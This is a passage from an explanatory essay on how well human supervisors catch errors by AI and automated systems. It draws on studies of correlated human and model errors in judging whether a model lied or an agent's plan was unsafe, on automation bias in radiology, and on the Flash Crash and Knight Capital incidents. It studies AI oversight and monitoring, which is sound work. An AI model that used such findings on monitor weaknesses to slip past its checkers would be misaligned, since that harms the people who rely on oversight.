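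Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, reports an even higher correlation, 0.77, between three models' errors in forecasting 568 events. That figure probably overstates how alike the models are. Spiro measures error as the forecast minus the outcome, so two forecasters who gave every event a 50% chance would have perfectly correlated errors, because their errors would depend only on the outcomes.

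### Are people's mistakes more independent?

People's mistakes seem more independent than a second model's would be. Kohli estimates that a panel of ten people is worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes on the same kind of task. However, Kohli treats the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, so a mistake that most people share counts as correct and can't lower the estimate.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) offers a better comparison, using human and AI answers to 3,957 questions with independent answer keys. The questions included whether a model was lying and whether an agent's plan was unsafe. Groups of three people were right 62.5% of the time and Anthropic's Sonnet model 65.3%. The correlation between human and model errors was 0.41, compared with 0.60 between the errors of Sonnet and Google's Gemini. If each checker missed 10%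 of faults, those correlations would mean that a human and a model together missed 4.7%, and two models together 6.4%.

People add some independence, but a correlation of 0.41 is still well above zero. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) also finds that human and model forecasting errors are positively correlated. Prompting models to be contrarian or to use different information made the correlation negative in only one of 12 combinations of prompt and task.

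It is also hard to know when to prefer the human answer. In Shi and colleagues' data, people were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of questions, so someone who always knew which answer to choose would have been right on 78.0%. None of the automatic methods in the study came close, and even the best method for each combination of task and model averaged 0.3 percentage points below the better of the two sources.

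### After people see the machine's answer

Most supervisors see the machine's answer before they give their own, which can make their mistakes less independent of the machine's. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it.

Shi and colleagues gave some raters Sonnet's three best answers, in random order and with short explanations. On questions Sonnet had got wrong on its own, groups with this help were right 20.6% of the time, compared with 36.7% for groups without it. With a different kind of assistance from Gemini, overall accuracy rose from 62.5% to 64.5%, but accuracy on questions Gemini had got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. An organisation that measured only overall accuracy would conclude that its supervisors had improved, even though they were correcting fewer of the model's mistakes. These comparisons between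 groups are observational, so they don't prove that the assistance caused the whole difference.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes an experiment that found a larger effect. Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy dropped from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The suggestions were wrong in 12 of the 40 test cases, far more often than in clinical use, and no patient's treatment depended on the answers. The experiment shows that bad advice can mislead experts, but not how often this happens in hospitals.

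An AI system can also mislead people by failing to flag a problem. Sánchez describes ten British screening readers who, when working alone, found a median of 71% of the cancers that an AI system had missed, but only 39% when they worked with the system. This was a small test with deliberately difficult cases. The problem may not be specific to AI, because in another experiment wrong advice harmed doctors' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI system or a human expert.

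How well people catch an AI system's mistakes seems to depend a lot on effort and motivation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system. They corrected fewer mistakes when corrections took extra work and when they had a more favourable view of AI. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and no sign of it in four. All four had experts doing tasks that matched their work, whereas many of the nine used online workers with little reason to check carefully.

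The evidence on time pressure is less consistent, according to *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026). That paper also describes a good way to measure the bias, which is to count how often people abandon a correct answer after seeing a wrong suggestion. This separates people the machine misled from people who would have been wrong anyway.

### How mixed teams perform on average

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It expresses each difference as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of individual results), with a correction for small samples.

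| What the human-AI combination is compared with | Average difference (g) |
|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 |
| The better of people alone and AI alone | −0.23 |
| The better of the two, when people alone beat AI | +0.46 |
| The better of the two, when AI alone beat people | −0.54 |
| The better of the two, in decision tasks | −0.27 |
| The better of the two, in creative tasks | +0.19 (not significant) |

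In a set of experiments that used the same design for different tasks, people advised by an AI did better than either alone on one task but worse than the AI alone on another. In identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI's advice 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI's advice 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. People needed this skill in nearly every experiment, because they made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems.

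The pattern has held for newer AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, had AI agents find and combine studies of generative AI, covering 420 papers by October 2026. People working with AI still outperformed people alone (g = 0.53) but did worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (g = −0.35). Only 171 of the 1,955 results included AI working alone, so the second figure is less certain. Teams in which people and AI handled different parts of a task tended to do better, although this could reflect the tasks researchers chose.

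In freestyle chess, players could consult any computer program. In 2005, two amateurs using ordinary computers won an online freestyle tournament against grandmasters who also had computer help. Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, credited the amateurs' skill in directing and comparing the programs. The advantage faded as chess programs improved, because a person who overrules a far stronger program is usually wrong. The table suggests that other teams of people and AI will also lose their advantage once the AI is better than the people, unless the people let it make some of the final choices.

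These averages don't settle whether supervision prevents collapse. A supervisor who slightly lowers accuracy on ordinary days may still be worth having if they stop a rare disaster, and experiments with a few dozen ordinary cases per person can't measure that benefit. But a supervisor who has become used to following the machine on ordinary days may not stop the rare disaster.

### What the Swedish mammography trial compares

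Much larger trials are possible in medicine. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the full results of a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two screening procedures. In the standard procedure, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the other, an AI program scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 and helped radiologists look for suspicious areas. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, one radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

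The table also includes the rate of cancers found at screening, which Sánchez reports from an earlier analysis of the same trial. Interval cancers are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next screening round, or within two years of a woman's last round.

| Result | Two radiologists, no AI | Radiologists with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 5.0 | 6.4 |
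| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found at screening) | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. The trial mainly tested whether AI increased interval cancers by more than 20%. The ratio of interval-cancer rates between the AI and control groups was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so the AI procedure passed because the upper limit was below 1.20. The trial didn't establish that AI reduces interval cancers, since the interval includes 1.

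Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those cancers and interval cancers. For the AI group, 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55) gives 80.5%. Most of the improvement comes from finding 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women at screening, as interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. Some of the additional cancers might never have caused harm, but the trial didn't measure this or deaths from breast cancer.

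This is strong evidence that radiologists can work well with AI when it directs their attention to the riskiest images. It doesn't show that the radiologists were necessary, because no group used AI alone. Another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, comes closer to testing whether they were. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, AI alone found 98% as many cancers as two radiologists, and one radiologist with AI found 104% as many. Neither result was significantly different from standard reading. Radiologists still met to discuss the examinations that the AI flagged. They had made their first readings without seeing the AI's result, as *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* notes, which kept those readings independent.

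### The Flash Crash

A radiologist can look at an image for as long as it takes, but a supervisor of automated trading may have only seconds. On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. That September, staff of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission released the *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, which describes a temporary loss of control that the market's own feedback made much worse.

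At 2:32 p.m., a large investor started selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are bets on the future level of the S&P 500 share index. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* (2010) explains that each minute the investor's program sold a number of contracts equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. If 10,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the program would sell 900 in the next.

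That rule relies on high volume as a sign of plenty of buyers, but volume also rises when traders pass the same contracts around. High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts at first. These firms avoid holding large positions, so they soon tried to sell as well, often to one another. According to the official report, they traded more than 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds, while their combined holdings grew by only about 200. If such trading raises the volume from 10,000 to 30,000 contracts a minute, the investor's program sells 2,700 instead of 900, although no new long-term buyer has appeared.

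The market had many firms, but their similar strategies made them poor substitutes for one another when they all wanted to sell. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, by 2:45 long-term sellers had sold about 80,000 contracts and long-term buyers had bought about 50,000, leaving about 30,000 with traders who didn't want to keep them. Meanwhile, offers to buy SPY, a fund that follows the same index, had fallen to a quarter of their morning level.

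At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the exchange stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. Selling pressure eased, buyers returned and prices began to recover. The investor's program kept selling until 2:51, so the recovery didn't depend on the original seller stopping. This makes it plausible that the pause broke the feedback, though one event can't show what would have happened without it.

The pause applied only to the futures market, and many individual shares continued to fall. Sharp price changes had triggered automatic stops in many firms' own trading systems, and their staff then had to decide whether to resume. Some firms withdrew completely, which was sensible for each of them because the prices might have been errors. But this left some shares with almost no buyers, and a few sold for a cent. Finextra's *Flash in the pan?* summarises the official finding that the loss of buyers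 and sellers led some securities to trade at absurd prices.

Both people and programs contributed to the collapse. Someone had chosen a selling program with no price limit, and cautious human decisions deepened the fall in individual shares. The safeguard that seems to have helped most needed no human judgement at the time.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The loss at Knight Capital, a US trading firm, began with a software fault rather than a narrowing feedback loop, but it shows what supervisors can do once a fast system has gone wrong. The firm's software split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. Feldman's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* explains that in late July 2012 a technician failed to copy new code to one of the firm's eight servers, and nobody checked. Old code on that server could no longer recognise when a customer's order was complete,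 so it kept sending smaller orders to the market.

This code was active when the market opened on 1 August. In 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, according to the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings*. Knight eventually lost more than $460 million, the SEC reported when it announced the charges.

Staff were present the whole time. The order records that Knight's system sent 97 automatic emails referring to an error before the market opened, but the firm hadn't designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived. Once trading began, staff tried to find the fault while the system was still running. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked correctly, which activated the old code there too. This made the problem worse, as a pilot's corrections do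 in a pilot-induced oscillation.

### Automatic limits and human judgement

Knight lost an average of about $170,000 per second over the 45 minutes. At that rate, the firm would lose about $51 million if a supervisor took five minutes to understand the problem and stop the system, but only about $170,000 if an automatic limit stopped it within a second. The real losses didn't build up evenly, but the comparison shows why adding more attentive staff is a poor remedy for a fault this fast.

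A limit can also stop a system before anyone knows the cause of the problem. At Knight, a program that compared the number of shares bought with the number customers had ordered could have done this without detecting the faulty server. US rules already required similar controls. WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* explains that firms with direct market access had to have controls against erroneous and duplicate orders, and against orders that exceeded preset credit and capital thresholds. According to Finance Magnates, one of Knight's failings was that it hadn't linked the account receiving the trades to automatic controls on the firm's total financial exposure.

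Limits work only for the quantities their designers chose to measure. A pause in futures trading didn't protect individual shares, and the automatic stops inside trading firms reduced the number of buyers. A price limit responds the same way whether a malfunction or bad news caused the fall. If a company has just admitted to fraud, its shares should fall, and a pause only delays this. A person given a few minutes to read the announcement can tell that the fall is justified.

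An automatic pause can contain the damage before anyone understands what went wrong, giving people time to find the cause and decide whether to restart. People also have to set the thresholds that trigger the pause, but they can do that in advance and test them on past data.

### What a supervisor needs

A supervisor needs enough time to act before harm becomes irreversible. Whether they have it depends on the system's speed as much as on the person, so a developer can give them more time by slowing the system down or making its actions reversible.

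The supervisor also needs information that doesn't come only from the machine. Recording the supervisor's judgement before revealing the machine's answer can help protect that independence, as can providing evidence without a verdict. Shi and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people relied on AI more appropriately when they saw search results and evidence without the model's conclusion.

Supervisors can lose skill after they start work. Sánchez describes 19 experienced doctors in Poland who began using AI to find adenomas, a type of growth in the bowel. When they worked without AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations in the three months before its introduction and 22.4% in the three months after. This was a before-and-after comparison, so differences between patients may explain some of the decline. The result still gives hospitals a reason to keep testing doctors'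 unaided skill, particularly if they expect doctors to take over when the system fails.

Finally, a supervisor needs the authority to stop the system before proving what is wrong with it. The SEC found that Knight lacked adequate written procedures for responding to serious technical incidents. A rule such as "if trades exceed orders, switch it off first" would have let staff act without a diagnosis. However, once an organisation can write a rule that precisely, a program can usually apply it faster, so people are most useful for failures that nobody has described in advance.
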